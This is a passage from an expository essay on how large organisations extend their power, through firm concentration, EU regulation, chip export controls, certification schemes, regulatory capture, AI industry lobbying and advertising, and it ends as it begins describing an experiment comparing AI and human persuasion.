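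It is harder to say how much of NGOs' growth this explains. Many large American NGOs rely heavily on government grants. This could be because donors prefer large contractors, or because the grants made these NGOs large, whatever their size when they first applied.

### Railways, telegraphs and computers

Railways, steamships and telegraphs helped the first very large American companies to form in the nineteenth century. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whose explanation Kwon and colleagues draw on, argued that mass production has high fixed costs, which a factory can cover only by selling a large volume. A factory could sell enough by shipping goods across the country, but not by serving one valley. By the later nineteenth century, prices of similar goods had converged across American regions, and regions were specialising in different manufactures, so the national market was largely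 in place before most of the measured rise in concentration. That market made large firms possible, but it cannot explain why concentration kept rising for another hundred years.

The telegraph and the telephone also made it cheaper to manage distant offices, and Coase expected such inventions to make firms larger. He noted in a footnote, however, that most inventions also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. If the telephone halves the cost of managing each task in the example of the firm with four tasks, the firm will take on nine. But if the telephone also halves the $100 cost of dealing with a contractor, the firm stays at four, and if the cost of contracting falls further, the firm shrinks. A technology's effect on firm size depends on which cost it reduces more.

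Coase also gave an example of large-scale production shrinking. When bonded labour declined in Russia, factories that had relied on overseers lost their purpose and work moved back into people's homes. Factories became worthwhile again when power machinery arrived after 1846.

Inside a firm, technology also affects who makes the decisions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that computers have two opposite effects. Information technology makes it easier for people to find things out for themselves. For example, a nurse with good diagnostic tools can treat patients who would once have needed a doctor. Communication technology makes it easier to ask someone else. A century ago, ambassadors in distant countries had to make major decisions alone, but now they can ask their ministries.

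In this model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager. The firm chooses between paying workers to learn more and paying managers to answer more questions. If workers can solve 80 per cent of their problems, and each question about the rest takes a tenth of a manager's time, one manager can supervise 1/(0.2 × 0.1) = 50 workers. If better information lets workers solve 90 per cent, the manager can supervise 100, and the workers make more of the decisions. If better communication instead halves the time each question takes, the firm might train its workers less, so that they solve only 60 per cent of their problems. The manager still supervises 1/(0.4 × 0.05) = 50 workers, but now decides 40 per cent of their problems instead of 20 per cent.

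Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. They asked plant managers how much freedom they had over investment, hiring, new products and sales, and how much workers had over the choice and pace of their tasks. They compared the answers with the technology each firm used. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which combines a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finance in one system. Workers had more autonomy in firms with computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal networks, which make communication easier.

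Such correlations might arise because firms that already delegate a lot buy different software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used two sources of variation that firms do not choose. One was distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major supplier of planning software began, because closer firms were more likely to have the software. The other was the difference in telecommunication costs caused by national regulation. The results became stronger, which supports the view that the technology caused the change.

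This is good evidence that computers do not simply centralise decisions. But delegating decisions within a firm is different from dispersing control among firms. A head office that lets its plant managers choose their own equipment still owns the plants and can take the decision back. If information technology also lets each manager supervise more people, it may help the firm to buy more plants.

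### Research, software and automation

The best long-run evidence on how technology affects concentration itself comes from an analysis that appears in the 2022 version of Kwon and colleagues' paper but not in the published one. They compared the top 1 per cent's share of assets in each industry with the share of the industry's investment that went to research and development (R&D) and information technology. The two tended to rise at about the same time. Both grew most in the earlier decades in manufacturing, and more recently in services and retail. Concentration started to increase around the 1960s among restaurants, when the big chains emerged, and around the 1970s in retail, as discount stores spread.

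The relationship is clear but modest. When one broad sector's R&D and IT share rose by 10 percentage points more than another's over twenty years, the share of assets held by its top 1 per cent of companies typically rose by an extra 2.7 points. For narrower industries, the extra rise was about 0.65 points. After allowing for trends common to all industries, changes in R&D and IT spending accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between broad sectors and 1 per cent between narrow ones, so most of the differences in timing must have other causes.

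Large firms may also report their research spending more thoroughly, in which case concentration could raise measured R&D rather than result from it. As a check, the study used breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Over the same period, concentration rose more in industries where breakthroughs grew faster, even after allowing for the total number of patents. Industries that became more concentrated also tended to increase their output faster, which would be surprising if the large firms had grown mainly by restricting supply to raise prices.

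Economies of scale do not explain why large firms' share of employment has stayed stable. Ma and colleagues, drawing on work by Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo, suggest that automation may be a reason. As machines became cheaper relative to labour, large firms were more willing to pay the fixed cost of automating, so they could expand their sales without hiring in proportion. If this is right, the gap between sales and employment should be smaller where automation is harder, which may be why it is small in retail and wholesale trade. Capital per worker has also increased much more in manufacturing than in trade since the 1940s. Both facts fit the proposal, but neither rules out other reasons, such as large manufacturers buying more of their parts from other firms.

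### Rival explanations

The American record does not support weak antitrust policy as the main reason firms grow so large, although many economists and politicians blame it for letting large firms buy or exclude competitors. Most of the increase in manufacturing concentration happened before the 1980s, when enforcement was generally tougher. Kwon and colleagues found no significant relationship between changes in concentration over four-year presidential terms and either the number of cases the Department of Justice brought or its antitrust budget. However, governments may enforce the law more strictly when they see firms consolidating, which would hide any restraining effect. The test also leaves out private lawsuits and the work of other agencies.

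Other laws clearly have limited the size of firms. Around half of the American states imposed special taxes on chain stores in the late 1920s and 1930s, and the chains' share of sales fell in those states. The movement against chains had mostly ended by the 1940s, but the most influential national chains took off only around the 1960s, so removing the legal obstacle was probably necessary for their growth but evidently not enough. Banking became more concentrated from the 1980s, when the government lifted restrictions on operating across state lines.

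Globalisation does not seem to fully explain the growth of large firms, though it might favour them because they can more easily pay the cost of entering foreign markets. American manufacturing concentrated quickly in the first half of the twentieth century, when trade did not grow relative to GDP. Sales concentration has also risen substantially even excluding exports. Trade may even work against large firms. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which Chinese imports hurt large American manufacturers more than small producers of specialised goods.

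Low interest rates may also have contributed in recent decades, since cheap borrowing may help leading firms expand more than it helps their rivals. They are a less convincing explanation for the whole century, because concentration also rose through periods of high interest rates. Ma and colleagues argue that any explanation specific to recent American history is at best incomplete, because concentration rose in many other countries too, often before the age of globalisation.

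There is also a dispute over how much concentration has risen. ITIF compared 851 narrowly defined American industries and found that the average share of the four largest firms rose only from 34.3 per cent in 2002 to 35.3 per cent in 2017. The share fell in 45 per cent of the industries. This average weights all industries equally, whatever their size, and the comparison covers only fifteen years. On the other hand, the census figures leave out imports, so they overstate concentration in industries that face foreign competition. In manufacturing industries with high imports, the share of the eight largest firms rose by 6.7 percentage points between 1997 and 2012, but by only 1.6 points after adjusting for imports.

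These findings are compatible with the long rise in national concentration, because a firm that enters many industries or places can become much larger without dominating any of them. Kwon and colleagues note that concentration in a particular local or product market may fall as large firms expand into more markets. Suppose ten towns each have one independent shop, all with equal sales. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade. The largest firm's share of national sales rises from 10 to 50 per cent, while the largest share in each town falls from 100 to 50 per cent. However, a farmer who supplies all the shops now depends on one buyer for half her sales.

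## How do rules extend power beyond what an organisation owns?

A supermarket chain that buys half of a farmer's crop can tell her which pesticides to use, although it owns none of her land. She can refuse, but then she has to find another buyer. Large organisations mostly extend their rules this way, by attaching conditions to something other people need, such as a market, a payment network, a certificate or a grant. The chain has reach rather than direct control, because the farmer still makes the final decision. Influence can also run the other way, since firms often help to write the rules they have to obey.

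### One market's law in other countries

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union regulates much of the world's commerce without other governments' agreement. A company that sells in the EU must meet EU standards there, and it often applies them everywhere because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure effect, foreign governments copy EU laws. Local companies that already meet the EU standard may lobby for this, and a small ministry may prefer copying a detailed foreign law to writing its own.

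Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the effect:

- the market is so large that companies cannot afford to leave it;
- its regulators have the skill and authority to enforce rules;
- its politicians want strict rules;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital;
- companies gain by following one standard everywhere, which she calls non-divisibility.

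The last condition explains why companies follow some EU rules worldwide and others only in the EU. Suppose a phone maker sells 10 million phones in the EU and 20 million elsewhere, and an EU rule adds $1 to the cost of each phone. Following the rule outside the EU as well would cost an extra $20 million. If making a separate version for other markets would cost $30 million, the company will sell the EU version everywhere. If it would cost $5 million, the company will make two versions. Sometimes the law or the technology makes it impossible to follow a rule only in the EU. For example, two global companies cannot merge in some countries and stay separate in others.

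Bradford says the effect was for a long time largely an unintended by-product of building a single European market. People outside the EU still have no vote on the rules. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects to this, and also to the adoption of rules without regard for local conditions. The objection is strongest against the de facto effect, because a national parliament can at least refuse to copy an EU law.

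### Control of a network's centre

A state can also enforce its rules abroad by threatening to cut foreign businesses off from its financial system. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies, including some with no American offices. France's finance minister protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". But a bank that loses access to the American financial system can do little international business, so foreign companies had good reason to comply.

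Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, attribute this power to the shape of economic networks. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to members who already have many connections, which makes those members still more useful to the next newcomer. Over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

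To use a hub, a government needs both authority over it and domestic laws and agencies for exercising that authority. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can use SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, both to collect information and to cut countries off. The United States can also make internet companies hand over information, but it has no domestic institutions for demanding that they disconnect another country. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances between countries to shrink as networks grew and dependence became mutual. Farrell and Newman reply that the main economic networks have become more centralised. They exclude commodities with many suppliers, because buyers can go elsewhere.

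AI chips are the current example. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and the US government applies its export law even to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In 2022 the government began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Since November 2023 the requirement has also covered sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

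The policy has sometimes loosened too. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A government can therefore use a chokepoint to raise money as well as protect its security.

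Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and a rule of 19 November 2026 targets this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian company that already has the chips may need American permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer. It also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

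Nvidia then announced that it would require companies renting out its chips to verify their users' identity and location, as Stepansky (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*. The American rule therefore reaches a customer in Singapore partly through a private company's terms of business, which also require chip rental companies to collect information about their users.

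US chip controls have changed what companies do far outside American territory, but they have not stopped the supply to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached the country. It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the US rule in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

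### Standards, contracts and platform terms

Companies cannot pass laws, so they make rules for outsiders mainly through contracts. Ruggie (2017), in *Multinationals as global institution*, gives the example of the iPhone 6, whose components came from 785 suppliers in 31 countries. The lead firm sets standards for the product and for how suppliers make it, and each supplier passes these standards on to its own suppliers. About 80 per cent of world trade, measured by the value of exports, involves such networks, although this figure counts a component again each time it crosses a border.

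The lead firm's legal responsibility is usually narrower than its influence. Ruggie points out that the law treats each supplier and subsidiary as a separate entity. The French oil company Total had nearly 900 subsidiaries and affiliates, and a parent company is generally liable for each only up to the amount it has invested. A lead firm can therefore demand a low price and a tight deadline, while the supplier is liable for any breach of safety law that results.

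Technical standards specify how products from different makers fit together, so they affect a whole industry. Engineers from interested companies write many of them in committees, and a large company can afford to send people to more meetings. If a standard includes a method the company has patented, the company can collect royalties from everyone who follows the standard, usually after promising to charge a reasonable rate. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a committee's choice can end up in national law.

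The owner of a platform can act faster. In April 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta, which sells advertising based on such data, estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 sales by about $10 billion. Millions of people gained some privacy from a rule that no legislature had passed. But Apple's power to make such rules has limits. In 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over the way it introduced this one.

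### Certificates and earmarked grants

NGOs have much less money than large firms, but they can make rules by influencing what firms buy. An NGO writes a standard for, say, fishing without exhausting the stock. Independent auditors check fisheries against it, and approved products may carry a label. If a big retailer then promises to stock only labelled fish, fisheries have a strong reason to apply. The conservation charity WWF and the food company Unilever founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) on this model in 1997. Environmental groups, timber companies and others had founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993.

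The MSC's influence depends heavily on retailers. In 2006 Walmart promised to buy all its wild-caught fresh and frozen fish for North America from MSC-certified fisheries within three to five years. In 2012 most of Alaska's big salmon processors left the MSC and backed a rival scheme. Walmart at first kept to its policy, but Alaskan politicians protested, and in 2014 it agreed to accept Alaskan salmon without the MSC label. Forest owners set up a competitor to the FSC in 1999, and it now certifies more land than the FSC does. Rival labels limit any one NGO's power over producers, but they also let producers choose the easier standard.

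Donors can influence an organisation by earmarking grants, or specifying what it may spend them on. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, receives compulsory contributions from its member states, which its governing assembly can allocate freely. Donors earmark most of its voluntary contributions. In 2018–19 compulsory contributions made up less than a fifth of the WHO's income. The Gates Foundation, which has no vote in the assembly, provided about a tenth, more than any government except the United States, and much of this was for eradicating polio. The foundation gives away about $9 billion a year, more than three times the income of the largest American aid NGO.

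Earmarking changes an agency's priorities only if the agency has little other money to move around. Suppose an agency has $100 million of unrestricted income and wants to spend a fifth of its budget on polio. If a donor adds $15 million for polio, the agency can spend less of its own money on the disease and still keep polio at a fifth of its budget. But if its unrestricted income is only $10 million, at least $15 million of its $25 million budget must go to polio, instead of the $5 million it would have chosen.

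The WHO is closer to the second case, so the foundation's grants have probably affected its priorities. But the assembly set the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, before the foundation existed. Governments also earmark most of their own voluntary contributions. In 2022 the member states agreed to raise compulsory contributions in stages until they cover half of the WHO's core budget, which would reduce every donor's influence.

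### Regulatory capture

In the cases so far, the organisation with power made the rule itself. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries also obtain rules from the state, and that the regulation of an industry is usually "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public.

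Stigler's argument depends on firms having more reason than households to pay attention to regulation. Suppose a rule keeps new competitors out of a market, costing each of 100 million households $1 a year and earning each of four firms $25 million. No household will hire a lobbyist to save $1, but each firm could spend millions and still profit. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter where trucks threatened the railways' business and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

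An industry can capture its regulator without bribery. Ruggie, using a classification by the political scientist Doris Fuchs, distinguishes three kinds of power: lobbying, structural power, such as a company's ability to move its factories elsewhere, and the power to define what counts as a problem. A regulator may also depend on the industry for technical knowledge.

The economist Luigi Zingales added a feedback loop in 2017. As Akimitsu (2026) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a firm with market power can use its high profits to lobby for political influence, and has a strong reason to do so because it would lose much if the rules its profits depend on changed. The firm uses that influence to protect its market power, which then pays for more influence. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot break such concentration in the narrowest parts of the AI supply chain because they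 are under foreign or state control. Governments contest control of these parts with export controls and industrial policy instead.

One problem with the theory of capture is that it can explain almost any outcome. Large firms may benefit from a strict rule because it burdens small ones, or from a weak rule because it leaves them alone. Industries also sometimes lose, as in 1978, when the United States removed federal control of air fares and routes although most large airlines objected. Whether a rule favours the firms already in a market therefore has to be checked case by case.

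### Do rules favour large firms?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, limits how organisations collect and share personal data. Most websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor separately, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses and test the regulation's effects unusually directly.

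Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded these contacts on more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018. They sampled the top 2,000 sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and visited them through a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after the deadline, sites used 15 per cent fewer vendors. Three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to others.

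By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration first rose by 25.3 per cent and was still 6.3 per cent above its earlier level at the end of the year. The short-term results are more reliable, because vendor use had been growing for years and there was no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Weak enforcement may also explain part of the reversal, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so the results do not show that Google or Facebook charged more.

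The same data give some support to the Brussels effect. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this may be because a GDPR fine can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue, not just its European revenue.

Rules can also restrain large firms. The French data regulator later fined Google €100 million and then €150 million over cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, and fined Facebook €60 million. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms from the start, as three American states have done for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models:

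| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

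A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks. The duties in New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

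A start-up with $20 million in revenue therefore does not have to pay for a compliance department, which removes one way regulation could protect the leading companies. However, the penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and much less for the largest developers, who may lose more money from the publicity.

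### AI companies in politics

Anthropic and OpenAI have sharply increased their spending on lobbying the US federal government. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times its earlier level, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double its earlier level. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. Digi.no reported these Financial Times figures in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the whole technology industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years earlier.

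These sums are tiny for the companies involved. ABC News cites an estimate that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investments in 2025. Lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence, because low spending could mean that lobbying achieves little or that it achieves a lot for little money.

Election spending has been much larger. American "super PACs" may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that some of the AI groups, with backing linked to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to block state AI rules and punish the politicians behind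 them. Nothing comparable exists at EU level, where a political party may accept at most €18,000 a year from one donor.

The results are mixed evidence for Zingales's loop. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge analysed the federal spending records for The Intercept. According to his figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and who lost his primary. In the general election, however, White found that most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

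The industry was also divided. One of the two networks, Public First, favours regulation and has received money from Anthropic, while the other, Leading the Future, opposes state rules. Companies with opposing aims may partly cancel out each other's influence. Even so, a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to propose an AI bill, and that decision would not appear in election results.

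A company can also try to influence a law by drafting it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, organisations that test AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

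A company proposing rules for its own industry fits Stigler's theory of regulation. But a company may also draft a bill because it wants regulation and has relevant expertise, and Anthropic had publicly supported California's SB 53 in 2025. Outsiders can compare the draft with the alternatives more easily than they can establish Anthropic's motives. If the safety advocates are right, the draft would have constrained developers less than the rival bill. Anthropic promised the revision only after the text became public, which suggests that secrecy makes it easier for a company to obtain favourable wording.

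### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the clearest test of the Brussels effect for AI. Its strictest duties, apart from bans, apply to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Companies must manage the risks, keep detailed records and let people oversee the system. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

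The delay mainly concerns two of Bradford's five conditions, regulatory capacity and political will. The Act relies on technical standards that set out how companies can comply, and the European standards committees had not finished them in time. Dozens of large European companies had also asked for a pause in 2025, so the pressure came from within Europe as well as from abroad. The EU has not abandoned strict rules altogether, since the same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people. *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, by the EU policy think tank CER, argues that the main causes of the effect, including the size of Europe's digital market, are largely unchanged. If the effect does fade, CER expects the cause to be European lawmakers' overconfidence. CER also notes that Britain and the United States have deliberately chosen a different approach to AI.

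Non-divisibility may be a more lasting obstacle. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can keep the required records and add human checks for its European customers only, and has little reason to do so elsewhere. But training a second large model just for Europe would be very expensive. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, have applied since August 2025. Most leading American developers signed the EU's voluntary code on how to meet these duties, although Meta refused. The Brussels effect in AI is therefore likely to be stronger for the few companies that train large models than for the many that use them.

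## How far do marketing and persuasion extend an organisation's influence?

Marketing lets an organisation influence people who do not depend on it. An app store can make developers accept its terms, but a soft drink company can only try to change what people want. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether advertising changes what people want. Large experiments have since found that its average effect is often very small, while recent experiments with AI have found much larger effects from a single conversation.

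### Do firms create the wants they satisfy?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that firms in rich countries create many of the wants they satisfy, which he called the dependence effect. If a firm has to persuade people to want a product before it can sell it, he reasoned, the sale is poor evidence that making more of it improves their lives. In *The New Industrial State* (1967) he explained why large firms in particular would do this. A carmaker commits money to a new model years before the first sale, so it tries to manage demand for the car.

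Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the wish to read novels, and that a learned want can still be important. He added that a producer can influence wants without determining them, because many others are trying to influence the same people.

Later economists saw advertising as more useful. Phillip Nelson treated it as information, because buyers learn from it that a product exists and can take a costly campaign as a sign that the seller expects them to come back. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1993 that advertising can be a complement to the product, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. In their theory, a glamorous advertisement for a watch may make the watch more enjoyable to wear without changing the wearer's tastes.

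These theories imply different responses to advertising. If advertising informs, it should mainly affect people who have not tried the product. If it complements the product, even well-informed buyers should pay more for advertised brands. If it creates wants, it should raise total spending on a type of product as well as move buyers between brands, and some buyers may regret a purchase once they know how the seller influenced them.

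The evidence varies by product. Daniel Ackerberg found in 2001 that advertisements for a new Yoplait yoghurt mainly affected households that had never bought it, which fits the information theory. The evidence on headache pills fits it less well. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found in 2015 that American pharmacists chose national brands over shops' own versions only 9 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the average consumer. Pharmacists know that both contain the same active ingredient. If advertising made the branded pill more satisfying, pharmacists should be willing to pay for it too, so the brands seem to profit from other buyers' ignorance. Neither study tests Galbraith's broadest claim, about the wants of a whole society, because researchers have no similar society without advertising to use as a comparison.

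### How well advertising works

The effect of advertising is hard to measure because firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. Toy sales and toy advertising both rise before Christmas, for example, and would do so even if the advertisements had no effect.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, dealt with this problem for 288 brands of American packaged goods. Firms buy most television advertising in bulk months ahead, so they cannot control exactly when and where each advertisement runs. Shapiro and colleagues compared sales across stores and weeks, adjusted for regional differences, seasons, national trends and prices, and treated the remaining variation in advertising as close to random.

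For the median brand, 1 per cent more advertising raised sales by 0.014 per cent (an elasticity of 0.014), so doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1 per cent. The mean elasticity was 0.023, and two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps because researchers were more likely to publish large effects.

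At this elasticity, large advertising budgets are rarely profitable. If a brand with $100 million in sales earns 30 cents on each extra dollar sold, increasing its advertising by 1 per cent brings in $14,000 of sales and $4,200 of profit. The increase is worthwhile only if it costs less than $4,200, so the brand should spend no more than $420,000 on advertising. More than 80 per cent of the brands lost money on their last dollar of advertising. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may rely on flawed studies, or may fear for their careers if they show that their own advertising was unprofitable.

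Online advertising can also look far more effective than it is. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, reports experiments at eBay. When eBay stopped paying two search engines to show its advertisements to people searching for its name, 99.5 per cent of the clicks it would have lost came through the free results instead. It then switched off its other Google search advertisements in a random selection of American regions for 60 days. Sales there fell by less than 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change. The researchers estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these advertisements, whereas a simple comparison of spending with sales had suggested a return of over 4,000 per cent.

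The advertisements did increase purchases by new and infrequent customers. This supports the information theory and suggests that search advertising may be worth more to an unknown shop than to a famous one.

Election campaigns do no better. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, in which campaigners visited voters at home. The earlier experiments suggested that contact in the last two months of an American general election persuades about 1 voter in 800, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. There was less evidence on television and online advertising. Contact many months earlier often changed people's survey answers at first, but the effect faded before election day.

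Campaigns had more success with ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, and moved the vote by about 3 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. Voters who know which candidate belongs to their party have little need for a leaflet to help them choose, but ballot measures usually have no party label. Persuasion therefore seems to work best when people have little else to guide their opinions.

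### Why small effects can matter

A small effect can decide a close contest. A campaign that persuades 1 in 800 of the 4 million voters it contacts gains 5,000 votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Large firms also gain more from small effects than small firms do, because the cost of filming an advertisement is fixed, while a 1 per cent rise in sales is worth $100 million to a company that sells $10 billion.

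Advertising may also keep competitors out. In the economist John Sutton's 1991 theory, firms advertise to raise buyers' opinion of their brands, and spend more as the market grows. A newcomer has to match that spending before it has many customers, and cannot recover the money if it fails. So a market can stay concentrated even when it grows large enough to support many more firms. As Shapiro and colleagues note, this depends on advertising having a lasting effect on demand. The small elasticities they found are evidence against such an effect for established packaged goods, but they measured effects over a year, and a brand's reputation may take decades to build.

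### Influence that is not sold as advertising

Companies also influence people by giving to charity. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied the charitable foundations of large American companies in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020). When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, its foundation tended to give more to charities in that member's district. They estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate giving was politically motivated, which amounted to two and a half times what companies' political action committees contributed to campaigns. Unlike those contributions, this giving is tax-deductible and hard for voters to trace.

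In a related study, Bertrand and colleagues found that charities became more likely to comment on a proposed federal regulation after receiving money from a company that had also commented on it. The charities' comments also resembled the company's. The company may have funded charities that already agreed with it. Even so, an official who reads both comments may think two independent organisations reached the same conclusion.

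NGOs can turn a company's marketing against it. In March 2010 Greenpeace released a parody of a Kit Kat advertisement to protest against Nestlé's use of palm oil from cleared rainforest. Two months later Nestlé promised to drop suppliers linked to deforestation. A well-known brand is a good target because shoppers can easily switch to a rival product, and the company may give in before sales fall. Such campaigns can succeed even when some of their claims are wrong. In 1995 Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, after a Greenpeace campaign and a consumer boycott. Greenpeace later apologised for greatly overestimating the oil left on board.

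State media can have larger effects because a government can limit the alternatives. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only some areas could receive NTV, the one national television channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated in 2011 that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. The party was only a few months old, so few voters had any loyalty to it. By contrast, Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas found that Russian television in Ukraine in 2014 mostly persuaded people who already sympathised with Russia.

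### The companies that sell the advertising

Google earned more than $260 billion from advertising in 2024, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). Meta earned about $160 billion and Amazon about $56 billion. Together, the three companies earned a little under half of the world's advertising revenue, which the advertising group WPP put at just over $1 trillion. All three grew faster than the market in 2025, which brought their share to about half.

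The companies that together receive half of the world's advertising money get their power more from businesses' dependence on them than from persuasion. A small shop that finds its customers through Google has to accept Google's prices and ranking rules, even if its advertisements change few minds. These companies have less than half of advertising's persuasive power because they mostly sell space to advertisers who compete with one another, and they earn money from a click even if the customer would have bought anyway, as eBay discovered.

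### AI as a persuader

AI can make one-to-one persuasion possible on a large scale, because software can answer each person's objections in millions of conversations at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

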